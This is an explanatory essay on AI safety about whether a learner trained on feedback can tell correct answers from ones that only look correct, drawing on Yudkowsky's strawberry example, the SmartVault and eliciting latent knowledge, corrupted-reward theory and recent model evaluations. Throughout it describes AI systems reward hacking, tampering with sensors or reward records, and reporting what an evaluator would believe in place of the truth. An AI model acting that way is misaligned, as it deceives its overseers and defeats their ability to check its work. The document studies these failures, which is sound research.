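# Whether a learner can tell being rewarded for correct answers from being rewarded for answers that look correct

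## How a fact becomes a training signal

In machine learning, a program improves at a task through examples or feedback, without a programmer writing out the steps. The feedback may come from a person who approves or rejects an answer, or from a second program that tests it. Either way, the feedback reflects only what the person or test could detect, so a wrong answer that looks right can be rewarded as much as a right one. Analyses of training usually assume that the feedback is correct. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, ask what a system would learn from incorrect feedback and whether it could notice the errors. This matters most when people want help with questions whose answers they cannot check, because nobody can give reliable feedback on those answers.

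### The vocabulary of training

The *learner* is the system being trained. Today it is usually a neural network, a large set of connected nodes in which numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Repeating this step many times produces a rule for turning inputs into outputs that no engineer wrote and none can simply read off the weights.

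In supervised learning, every training example pairs an input with a *label*. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a label as the "answer" or "result" portion of an example, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. It has a separate entry for *ground truth*, which begins with the word "Reality." The *loss* measures how far the learner's prediction is from the label. If the label on a house is a price of $345,000 and the learner predicts $340,000, the loss, on the simplest measure, is 5,000. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the learner's weights step by step to reduce the loss. If a clerk had mistyped the price as $435,000, the loss would be 95,000 and training would move the prediction towards the wrong price, because the loss depends only on the prediction and the label.

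Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a *reward*, a number that the learner receives after acting. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines reward as the numerical result of an action "as defined by the environment". This fits chess, where the rules determine who won. But for a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, the "environment" often includes paid raters or users who click a thumbs-up. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and code, they can often have a program check the answer instead, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls verifiable rewards.

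Some of these signals do not concern correctness. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists, such as when judging which poem is better. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even for factual questions, the answer a rater chose is often only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. A label recording that answer A beats answer B can therefore be correct as a comparison even when A is false.

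The *training distribution* is the range of cases from which the developers draw their examples. *Generalisation* is the learner's ability to predict correctly on cases it has not seen. Google's definition of machine learning covers new data only if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and the glossary describes the ideal form of this condition as useful in theory but almost never found in practice. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the learner will predict well on cases of a different kind.

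### From a strawberry to a button

An example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), shows how far a label can be from the fact behind it. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, he imagines developers who want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To convey what a strawberry is, one person (User1) places various objects on the pedestal. Another (User2) watches and presses a button to mark a positive example whenever she sees a strawberry there.

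Yudkowsky describes a chain of causes in which a farm produces a strawberry, User1 puts it on the pedestal, and User2 sees it, classifies it as a strawberry and presses the button. The developers intend the training signal to indicate the strawberry, which comes early in the chain, but the signal is produced by User2's judgement and button press at the end.

After training, the AI can produce objects of its own. It might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool User2, or a small robot that sprouts legs, runs to the button and presses it. Neither puts a real strawberry on the pedestal, but both count as positive examples to anyone who judges by whether the button was pressed. If the AI tried out the robot to learn what the developers meant, the result would only support the idea that they meant the button.

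Mistakes during training make the problem worse. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The peel on the control-room floor explains that label, and no fact about strawberries does. Yudkowsky concludes that concepts further down the chain will fit the labels better, because a later event reflects everything before it, including any errors along the way. The concept that fits best is "whatever makes the button go down".

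He attaches two conditions to this conclusion. Training must aim purely at predictive accuracy, and the learner must understand the world well enough to model User2 and the button. His argument also depends on User2 having made mistakes. If User2 had pressed the button for every strawberry and for nothing else, "strawberry on the pedestal" and "button pressed" would fit the training cases equally well.

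Yudkowsky did not think the difficulty was insurmountable. He suggested that an algorithm might look for a simple, direct relation between object and label and reject any relation that depends on a model of User2. He worried that the algorithm would still learn such a model, encoded as very complicated "properties" of the strawberry. To test this, he sketched a toy experiment in which a simulated User2 makes systematic errors and the AI can reach a button.

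### Truth, verdict and recorded signal

Three points on the chain are enough for most purposes. The *truth* is whether a strawberry is on the pedestal. The *verdict* is the conclusion of the *evaluator*, which is the person, program or other model that judges the case. The *recorded signal* is the label or reward that reaches the training algorithm. The plastic strawberry makes the verdict differ from the truth, while the banana peel makes the recorded signal differ from the verdict, because User2 never believed that the scarf was a strawberry.

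Some work on human feedback makes the same division. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models the rater's intended preference as one stage and a later stage in which outside factors may flip it. The chance of a flip varies from example to example, and the paper uses this model to make training less sensitive to flipped records.

The *correct-label assumption* is the assumption that the signal used in training matches the truth in every training case. It holds when three conditions hold:

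1. the evaluator's verdict is true;
2. the record matches the verdict;
3. the training algorithm uses the record unaltered.

Let *t* be the truth about a case, *v* the verdict, *r* the record and *u* the value the algorithm uses. If *v* = *t*, *r* = *v* and *u* = *r*, then *u* = *t*. These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, because with yes-or-no labels two errors can cancel, though not reliably. For example, if User2 mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one and then presses the wrong button, the record is still correct.

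The assumption covers only training cases, so it can hold even if the learner is wrong on every other case. It also presupposes that the label measures what the developers care about. Google's *Datasets*, a course page for beginners, distinguishes direct labels from proxy labels, such as a magazine subscription used to indicate bicycle ownership. A company could record every subscription correctly and still have wrong labels for who owns a bicycle.

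### The SmartVault

In a second scenario, the learner operates machinery that its evaluator cannot follow. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so an AI does. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge such forecasts, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks actions whose forecasts the model rates highly.

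Some of those action sequences are too complicated for any person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on people always outsmarting a system that searches for plans. They argued that the predictor must in some sense represent the interference, or it could not have forecast the picture so accurately. They proposed training it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The difficulty is then that someone has to supply the right answers for training.

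The vault now also has a keyboard. After each attempted robbery, the owner looks at the screen and types "safe" or "stolen", and these entries train the AI. In each case below, the diamond is gone and one condition fails.

| What happens | Truth | Verdict | Record | Value used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fake diamond sits on the pedestal and the owner accepts it | stolen | safe | safe | safe |
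| The owner sees an empty pedestal but hits the wrong key | stolen | stolen | safe | safe |
| A programming error reverses every entry before training | stolen | stolen | stolen | safe |

The last column is the same in every row, but the remedies have little in common. A better camera might expose the fake but would not fix the programming error. The wrong key in the middle row is an accident, but an AI that controls the building might also be able to change the entry. Theoretical work usually rules out this kind of *tampering*. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the conditions for a reward function to work as intended typically include that the system does not alter the function's source code or the feedback used to train that function.

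*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a language model trained to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, with labellers picking the best of several summaries. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for the Reddit posts and 98% of the time for the news. Labellers preferred its output to the reference summaries in 96% and 84% of comparisons respectively. The researchers could explain the copying by the fact that copied sentences usually stay true, but they did not think this explained the labellers' preference over the reference summaries. They concluded that the labellers had been rating something other than the quality the researchers wanted, perhaps because copying is quick to check for.

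Their figures on agreement also support this. When shown four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers chose the same one as best 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller 38%. Random choice would give 25%. The labellers seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', though the margins of error nearly meet. The researchers' disagreement with one another also shows that summaries are hard to rank, so some of the gap between verdict and "truth" here may exist because a good summary is not fully defined.

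The third condition failed in the same project, on a different task. The model was meant to continue stories in a positive tone, and the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative. Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward and also of a penalty for drifting away from natural language, so the output stayed fluent. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training had finished. The labellers' low ratings could be accurate and still cause this, because the reversed sign turned them into rewards.

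This project also had a second evaluator, a separate reward model that had learned from people's choices. People labelled at most 60,000 samples, while the model in training went through two million episodes, with the reward model scoring its answers. In such a set-up, information about the truth passes through two steps, first from the people to the reward model and then from the reward model to the learner, and the three conditions apply to each step.

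### Three meanings of "telling the difference"

Whether a learner can tell a signal that tracks correctness from one that tracks the appearance of correctness is three separate questions.

One question is whether the learner has any information, in its data or anything else it can access, that differs between the two situations. If every object that looked like a strawberry in training was a strawberry, the labels are the same in both, and even a more intelligent learner could not tell the situations apart from the labels alone. A plastic strawberry that User2 accepted would change this, provided something else in the learner's input showed that it was plastic.

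Another question is about *selection*, meaning which rule the training procedure will produce. Training ends with a particular set of weights even when the data fit more than one rule. Christiano and colleagues compare a learner that reports its own best estimate of the truth with one that predicts what a human evaluator would say. They note that the two have identical loss when the humans make no mistakes in training, and that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find".

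Suppose the learner's internal workings already distinguish a real diamond from a convincing picture of one, which is enough to count as "knowing both". The remaining question is which of the two it will pursue in its answers and actions. Similarly, if a student knows the right answer to an exam question and also knows that the marking scheme misprints it, what she writes down depends on whether she wants to be right or to get the mark.

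Training data can contain evidence that a learner fails to use. The banana-peel incident is in the data, so there is evidence that the labels follow the button. But a learner that doesn't understand User2 may treat the scarf as noise and finish training with a usable concept of strawberries. Yudkowsky considered a system like this that comes to understand User2's psychology only later, when it is far more capable. The concept that fits the data better first becomes available to it then, after a development phase in which nothing seemed wrong. A proof that the data cannot separate truth from appearance also does not predict which rule a given training run will produce, and even a learner found to represent both could act on either.

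## What a learner can infer from its rewards alone

More rewards do not always help a learner find out whether those rewards are correct. Nik Khah (2026) illustrates this with a simple game in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*. Exactly one of two buttons, M and W, pays a point. The player presses one button per round and never sees the payout, only a scorekeeper's report of it. For four rounds M pays and the reports are accurate. Then the reports flip, and the scorekeeper reports nothing for M and a point for W.

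Either the payouts swapped and the scorekeeper still reports every result correctly, or the payouts stayed the same and the scorekeeper began to report the opposite of every result.

| Button pressed after round 4 | If the payouts swapped | If the scorekeeper is lying |
|---|---|---|
| M | pays 0, report says 0 | pays 1, report says 0 |
| W | pays 1, report says 1 | pays 0, report says 1 |

Whichever button the player presses, the report is the same under both stories. The player therefore enters round 6 with the same history in both cases, and any strategy based on that history leads to the same press. The next report is then the same too, and so on for as long as play lasts, so no sequence of presses can reveal which story is true.

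Reports that never flip are also ambiguous, because if the payouts swap at the same moment the scorekeeper starts lying, the two changes cancel. A flip therefore shows that exactly one of the two changes occurred, but not which one.

The player may have reason to think one story is likelier, for example because swaps are three times as common as lies in games of this kind. The odds will still be three to one after a thousand rounds, because evidence changes the odds between two explanations only when it is more probable under one than the other. Yet the player has to choose a button, and which button is better depends on which story is true.

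### True reward, observed reward and corruption

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe the general problem. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Their version, the *corrupt reward* decision process, separates the reward that a state deserves from the one that the learner sees:

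- the *true reward* Ṙ(*s*) is the value of state *s* by the designers' standard, between 0 and 1;
- the *corruption function* C<sub>*s*</sub> turns the true reward in state *s* into a possibly different number;
- the *observed reward* R̂(*s*) = C<sub>*s*</sub>(Ṙ(*s*)) is the number that reaches the learner.

The designers want a high total true reward, but the learner can base its actions only on the observed reward. The corruption function covers every kind of error that makes the observed reward differ from the true reward, including a supervisor's misjudgement, a software bug and a hijacked reward channel.

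One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, the corruption function returns 1 whatever the true reward is, and everywhere else it leaves the reward unchanged. In a real case, a learner trained on a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. A learner can reduce random noise by averaging many observations, but averaging doesn't remove errors like these, because the robot would observe a reward of 1 every time it stood in the shower.

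The two-button game fits this model if "pressing M after round 4" counts as a different state from "pressing M before". The corruption function then leaves rewards unchanged for an honest scorekeeper and swaps 0 and 1 for a lying one.

### The impossibility theorem

Everitt and colleagues measure a learner's performance by its *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with a strategy that knows the environment from the start. Their Theorem 11 covers the case where the learner knows nothing about the errors, so any true rewards and any corruption function are possible. In that case, every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

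The proof pairs every environment with one in which the true rewards are reversed, so that Ṙ(*s*) becomes 1 − Ṙ(*s*). A state with true reward 0.9, for example, has true reward 0.1 in the reversed environment. The corruption function there first undoes the reversal and then applies the original corruption. The learner therefore observes the same rewards in both environments and behaves identically in both. But the true rewards it collects in the two add up to 1 per step, so a higher true reward in one means an equally lower true reward in the other.

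Suppose 100 rounds of the two-button game remain after the flip. A player who always presses W earns 100 points if the payouts swapped and none if the scorekeeper is lying. A player who tosses a coin can expect 50 either way. Someone who knew the truth would earn 100 in both cases, so any player's regrets in the two cases add up to 100, and the larger is at least 50. The general proof applies the same reasoning to the environment where the best and worst strategies are furthest apart.

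The theorem limits what a strategy can guarantee against every possible error, but a particular learner may still do well in a particular environment. Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true rewards. They conclude that designers must state how the two are related. Assuming that most observed rewards are correct would exclude many of the mirror images, because reversing the true rewards usually makes nearly all the observed ones wrong.

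### Two states, at most one of them corrupt

Their smallest example makes such an assumption. There are two states, the possible rewards are 0 and 1, and the learner knows that at most one state is corrupt. The learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second.

| True rewards (first state, second state) | Which states must be corrupt | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | neither | yes |
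| 0, 0 | the second | yes |
| 1, 1 | the first | yes |
| 1, 0 | both | no |

The learner can rule out one of the four combinations. It cannot rule out any others by revisiting the states, because it will see the same reward in each state every time.

The learner can still act well in this example, because the second state gives at least as much reward as the first in all three remaining cases. If both states could be corrupt, the combination 1, 0 would be possible again and the learner would have no safe choice.

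This problem can arise in much larger environments, even when the observed rewards are correct in nearly all states. Everitt and colleagues consider a learner that treats observed rewards purely as evidence and tries to maximise the expected true reward. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best to it. They then construct a second environment with the same observed rewards, in which that state has the lowest true reward and a state that looked poor has the highest. Only those two states are corrupt, but the learner observes the same rewards and so behaves as before. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average regret approaches 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. This shows that trying to maximise the true reward is not enough if the learner cannot find out which rewards are true. The figure does not show how often a learner would meet such an environment, because Everitt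 and colleagues built this one to be as unfavourable as possible.

A learner in this position can still limit the damage by picking at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of choosing the state with the highest observed reward. The paper analyses this method, called *quantilisation*. Suppose that one state in 1,000 is corrupt, high rewards are common and the learner can stay in any state it likes. With a threshold of about 0.97, roughly 32 states qualify, so the learner has about a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the corrupt one. Its average regret is guaranteed to be at most about 0.06. The learner never finds out which state was corrupt, and the guarantee is weaker where high rewards are rare or hard to keep getting.

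### Observing a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner sees the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state gives too high a reward, the learner therefore sees nothing that contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, in which the learner can receive information about the reward of one state while it is in another. The house robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any value.

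In the two-state example, suppose the learner can now see both rewards from each state, and from both states it sees 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If the true rewards were different, both states would be giving false information. Since at most one can do so, the learner can conclude that the rewards it sees are true.

This conclusion relies on the assumptions that corruption depends on where the learner is when it looks and that only a limited number of places are corrupt. These assumptions suit a faulty sensor. If the shower damages the robot's sensor, the robot gets bad information about everything while it is in the shower and good information once it leaves.

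Theorem 19 gives the general result. A learner that can reach every state can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2*q* places, where *q* is the largest number of places that may be corrupt. With *q* = 1, three places are enough, because two correct observations outnumber one false one. Two places were enough in the example only because they agreed. If they had disagreed, the learner would have known that one was corrupt but not which.

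The authors judge that two sources of feedback could realistically meet these conditions: stories, which people can tell almost anywhere about almost any situation, and careful human evaluation once the system is back in the laboratory. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable because it mostly reveals the value of states a few steps away. *REALab* (2020) extends the model from rewards to other kinds of feedback, and *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) turns decoupling into a training method.

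A majority vote does not protect against an error that all the observers share. If User2, the person who presses the button in Yudkowsky's strawberry example, accepts a plastic strawberry, she may accept it from every angle, and so may three colleagues who were taught to look for the same features. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor's irrational choices or mistaken evaluations probably require different assumptions than a faulty sensor does. They note that without any assumptions, even a learner with decoupled feedback cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every observation is corrupt in a consistent way. This is a serious restriction for a learner trained on human judgements. Extra opinions help to the extent that their errors differ, and the learner cannot tell from the opinions alone how much they do.

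### One verified record

In the two-button game, a single independent check would show whether the scorekeeper is lying or the payouts have swapped. Suppose a trusted record shows that pressing M in round 5 paid 0, as the scorekeeper reported. If the rules require a scorekeeper who starts lying to lie in every later round, this one is honest and the payouts must have swapped. Nik Khah tested whether language models draw this conclusion.

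Each prompt explained the rules, gave the reports for eight rounds and asked whether the source had been accurate since round 5. He combined the presence or absence of each hidden change to get four situations. When two situations produced the same reports, their prompts differed only in the verified record, so nothing else could reveal the answer. The recorded result was 0 as often as 1, so a model had to compare it with the report. He used 64 versions of the game in four writing styles, and the models had to reply with a single letter, with no written reasoning.

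Nik Khah also ran several controls. In one, he removed the record to see what the models assumed by default. In another, he stated the answer without the record to check that they could read the task. A third included both the answer and the record. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 62% with the answer stated, and he set its other results aside. The table gives the accuracy of the three larger models with the record. For honest sources, the figure in brackets is the accuracy with the answer stated and no record.

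| Model | Lying source, payouts unchanged | Lying source, payouts swapped | Honest source, payouts unchanged | Honest source, payouts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 93.8% | 84.4% (100%) | 75.8% (95.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 61.7% (100%) | 41.8% (88.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 74.2% (96.1%) | 52.3% (74.2%) |

The models nearly always caught a lying source, but they often accused an honest one. A high catch rate doesn't by itself show that a model can tell the two apart, because a model that always answered "lying" would catch every liar. Qwen2.5-72B accused the honest source 38% of the time even when nothing had changed and the record agreed with the report.

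With the record, the three models made some use of the evidence and did not simply treat a flip in the reports as proof of lying. They scored between 76% and 87% overall and agreed with that rule only about half the time. A model that always followed the rule would be right in two of the four situations and score 50%. Without the record, the models' answers were much closer to the rule. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, answered "lying" every time the reports had flipped and 19% of the time when they had not.

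Details with no bearing on honesty also affected how often the models cleared an honest source. The Qwen models cleared honest sources 24 to 35 percentage points less often when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5. Llama's accuracy depended more on which letter stood for "honest". These two factors always varied together in the first set of games, so Nik Khah ran a second set with the letters reversed to separate them. Neither factor changed accuracy on lying sources by more than 3.5 points.

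Nik Khah had fixed rules for discounting results before the main runs, and they weaken some of the most striking figures. One rule discounts a result if the model scores below 90% with the answer stated. Another discounts it if the model does better with the record alone than with the record and the stated answer together. The registered wording left open whether to apply the rules to a model's average or to each situation. On the averages, all three models pass. Applied to each situation, the rules discount four results:

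- Qwen2.5-72B on an honest source with swapped payouts, because it scored 88.7% with the answer stated;
- Llama on the same situation, because it scored 74.2% with the answer stated;
- Llama on an honest source with unchanged payouts, because it scored 74.2% with the record alone and 70.7% with the answer added;
- Llama on a lying source with swapped payouts, by a margin of one prompt in 256.

On this stricter reading, only the two Qwen models provide evidence that models wrongly accuse honest sources. The clearest remaining result is the 61.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 100% on the same histories when the answer was stated.

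The models also often acted as though a report were true after working out that its source was lying. The last two rounds introduced a new pair of buttons, and a separate prompt asked which of them gave a reward. A model that knows the source reports the opposite of every result should choose the button that the source said had lost. On histories where they had correctly identified a liar, the Qwen models did this 12 to 20% of the time and Llama 37 to 44%.

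The experiment is reported in a single preprint by one author and used open-weight models that others have since surpassed. A model allowed to reason in writing might recognize honest sources as honest more often. The prompt also helped the models considerably by stating that the source might lie, that a liar would lie every time and that the record was trustworthy. Because no training took place, the experiment shows what an already trained model infers from a written history, not what a learner would become if such reports determined its rewards.

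### Tests of newer models

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) reports the nearest test on current systems, which gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports. When a trusted record stated the disputed fact, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and Kimi-K2.6 answered correctly in about 97 to 100% of the main scenarios. This task is easier than Nik Khah's because the record gives the answer directly, so the model doesn't have to work out whether a source is honest.

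The models differed far more when they had only the sources' past accuracy to go on. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. All five models identified the source with the better record at least 98% of the time. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how far the models' choices moved towards the newly reliable source. The shift was 100 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol, 88 for Kimi-K2.6, 73 for Grok 4.3, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.4. The study sets no correct answer for these unresolved cases, but GPT-5.4 recognised the difference in reliability and barely used it in its choices. Instructions can increase the shift. For one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 1 point to 64 when the prompt restated and organised the evidence and added a rule for weighing it.

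Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested whether models can tell a user who corrects a real mistake from one who pushes a wrong answer. Their score measures how much more readily a model gives way to the first user than to the second, separately from its general readiness to give way, and a score of 0 means no discrimination. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way to both kinds of user at least 96% of the time. Unlike the player of the two-button game, these models had an independent source of information, because they could rework the question themselves. A citation to a textbook that the model could not consult made four of the seven models worse at telling the two users apart.

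A model may also fail to use a check that it can perform. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 detected fabricated statistics every time when it judged a source in isolation. When it had to combine several sources, the same fabrications moved its estimate as much as valid statistics did.

False information does the most harm when nothing later contradicts it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave older models a search tool for answering questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with accurate search results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 when every search returned the wrong passages. It scored 39.1 when only the early results were misleading and later searches could return accurate ones.

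None of these studies tests whether a newer model can tell a change in the world from a source that has begun to lie, so it is unknown whether newer models still tend to accuse honest sources. Evidence also suggests that models make little use of rewards they only read. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, showed six models their past attempts and the reward for each. Flipping, randomising or removing the rewards barely changed how much the models improved. Rewards work differently in training that adjusts the weights, where they change the learner even if it has drawn no conclusion about them.

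## Why perfect labels fit two different learners

Even if every training label is true, training can produce either an *honest reporter*, which gives its best estimate of the truth, or an *evaluation simulator*, which gives its best prediction of the evaluator's verdict. Their answers differ only after training, on cases the evaluator would get wrong.

For a case *x*, a perfect honest reporter outputs the truth, *t*(*x*), and a perfect evaluation simulator outputs the verdict, *v*(*x*). When the labels are the evaluator's verdicts and are all assumed correct, *t*(*x*) = *v*(*x*) in every training case, so the labels cannot distinguish the two learners.

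Christiano and colleagues, who used the SmartVault to illustrate the problem, called these learners the "direct translator" and the "human simulator". The names describe how each learner computes its answers, so a human simulator need not want to please or deceive anyone.

### Two ways to compute an answer

Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the *reporter*, to the SmartVault's predictor. The reporter answers questions in words and can use everything the predictor computed while forecasting the camera's picture. People train the reporter by asking it about easy cases in which a weak AI operates the vault. They can follow everything this AI does, and any tampering with a sensor is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly once a stronger AI is in charge and people can no longer follow what happens.

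To show how this could fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. The probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. One variable might be the voltage on a wire, and another might be whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fills in the first part of the video and the planned actions, which it already knows, then calculates probabilities for all the other variables. These include the second part of the video, which is its forecast. Any tampering that affects the forecast must appear somewhere in those probabilities.

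The person who labels the examples has her own Bayes net, with different variables. She sees both parts of the video and the list of actions, works out what probably happened, and answers the question.

An honest reporter computes its answer in three steps:

1. It reads the predictor's probabilities for the predictor's own variables.
2. It translates them into the person's variables.
3. It answers the question from the translated variables.

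For example, the predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". To translate, the reporter searches the points for the diamond and picks the matching value.

An evaluation simulator ignores most of what the predictor has worked out:

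1. It reads only the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast.
2. It works out what the person would conclude from seeing them.
3. It gives that conclusion as its answer.

Invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the predictor predicts that a certain action sequence will replace the camera feed with a recording, and that there is a 98% chance the diamond will then leave the building. An honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone. The owner doesn't understand the action sequence, so she starts from a 5% chance of theft and an independent 0.1% chance that the camera shows a false picture. She would see a diamond on the screen if it were still there (95%) or if it were gone and the picture were false (5% × 0.1% = 0.005%). After seeing one, she would put the chance of theft at about 1 in 19,000. An evaluation simulator reproduces her reasoning and answers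 that the diamond is safe.

The table shows how both learners answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

| Case | In the training data? | Truth | Person's label | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear theft: the camera shows a robber leaving with the diamond | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Clear safety: nothing happens and the diamond stays in view | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
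| Undetectable tampering: the diamond is gone but the picture looks normal | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The training loss is an average over the training examples. If *f* is the learner, *x<sub>i</sub>* the *i*-th case, *y<sub>i</sub>* its label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, then

*L*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*).

The formula contains the learner's answers but nothing about how it reached them. Both learners give the same answer to every training case, so the sum is the same for both. Adding any number of clear cases would not change this. Both learners also answer every training case correctly, so training has no errors to correct.

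The tampering case would separate the two learners, but the person would wrongly label it "yes". Including that label would break the assumption that every label is correct, and it would favour the simulator. If the developers leave out every case that people might misjudge, they keep the labels correct but also remove every case on which the learners differ.

### Whether the model is too simple

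Christiano and colleagues accept that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. But they want a training strategy that works however the predictor reasons, and some predictors might reason like one at least some of the time. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honest answers easier to obtain. This defence works for someone who wants a guarantee, but it doesn't show that real systems contain anything like the two reporters.

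They also give a version precise enough to write as a program. In the Game of Life, a mathematical toy world, every cell of a grid is alive or dead, and fixed rules determine the next state from the current one. The predictor knows these rules and assigns a probability *P*(*w*) to each possible history *w* of the grid. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in each large block, and they use these totals to infer "objects", such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally.

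Suppose someone asks for the probability that such an object is at a certain place and time. The honest reporter looks up the pattern of cells that corresponds to the object and adds up the probabilities of all histories with that pattern in that place:

honest answer = Σ *P*(*w*) × [1 if *w* contains the pattern there, otherwise 0].

The evaluation simulator reduces each history to the totals *o*(*w*) that people would see and uses the probability that they would infer from them:

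simulator's answer = Σ *P*(*w*) × *P*<sub>human</sub>(object there | *o*(*w*)).

If the totals always reveal the object, the two sums are equal. They differ if some other arrangement of cells produces the same totals.

The authors count a wrong answer as a failure of this kind only if the system understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong and the system knows it is wrong. They do not formally define knowledge, but they consider a diamond swapped for a fake a clear case, since the forecast depends on the swap. There is some evidence that real models hold information they do not report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers recovered information related to the truth from a model's internal activity without labelling any of it.

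### The formal version

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem. It describes training with a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayes net that also includes decisions and rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision-maker knows the variable's value. All other variables are *latent* for the decision-maker, who can only infer them.

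In one of their examples, an AI learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct. The diagram needs four variables:

- *Y* is whether the code is correct;
- *D* is the AI's answer;
- *E* is the engineer's verdict on the code;
- *U* is the reward, which is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise.

During training the engineer can tell whether the code is correct, so an arrow runs from *Y* to *E*. Later the AI has to judge adversarial code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. She can no longer observe *Y* and has to guess it from whatever else she can see.

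The AI may guess better than the engineer even if both look at the same code. Friedl and colleagues compare this to a drone that sends its laser-scanner readings to a human operator. The operator receives all the data but cannot interpret it, while the drone's AI can use it to estimate the shapes of nearby objects.

#### Truthful and honest answers

An answer is *truthful* if it matches the actual value of *Y*. It is *honest* if it is the value that the AI itself considers most probable. In symbols, the answer *y* is honest if, for every possible value *ŷ*,

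Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y* | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the AI observes),

where Pr<sub>A</sub> stands for the probabilities in the AI's own model of the world.

A football referee can be honest and still make a false call. If he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, he may repeat one of their rare mistakes. If his linesmen are always right, he may still overrule a correct report because he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them.

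The distinction between truthful and honest answers matters because developers can check some answers against the facts but usually cannot check them against the AI's beliefs. They therefore have to reward truthful answers and hope the AI learns to give honest ones. Friedl and colleagues show that this can work in principle. If the available information settles the answer and the AI is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so truthful and honest answers are the same. The result requires, among other things, that the AI's answers affect nothing except its reward, so it does not apply to an AI that can influence the engineer.

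#### What the theorem proves

In the theorem, an agent is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it acts in the best possible way for its reward in each of them, even when circumstances change. Suppose an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, and its reward depends on the real weather. If a robustly capable AI learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind", it stops repeating that reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

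A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* if two different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in every training situation. The table below illustrates this for the code example, with invented numbers. The percentages are the AI's own estimates.

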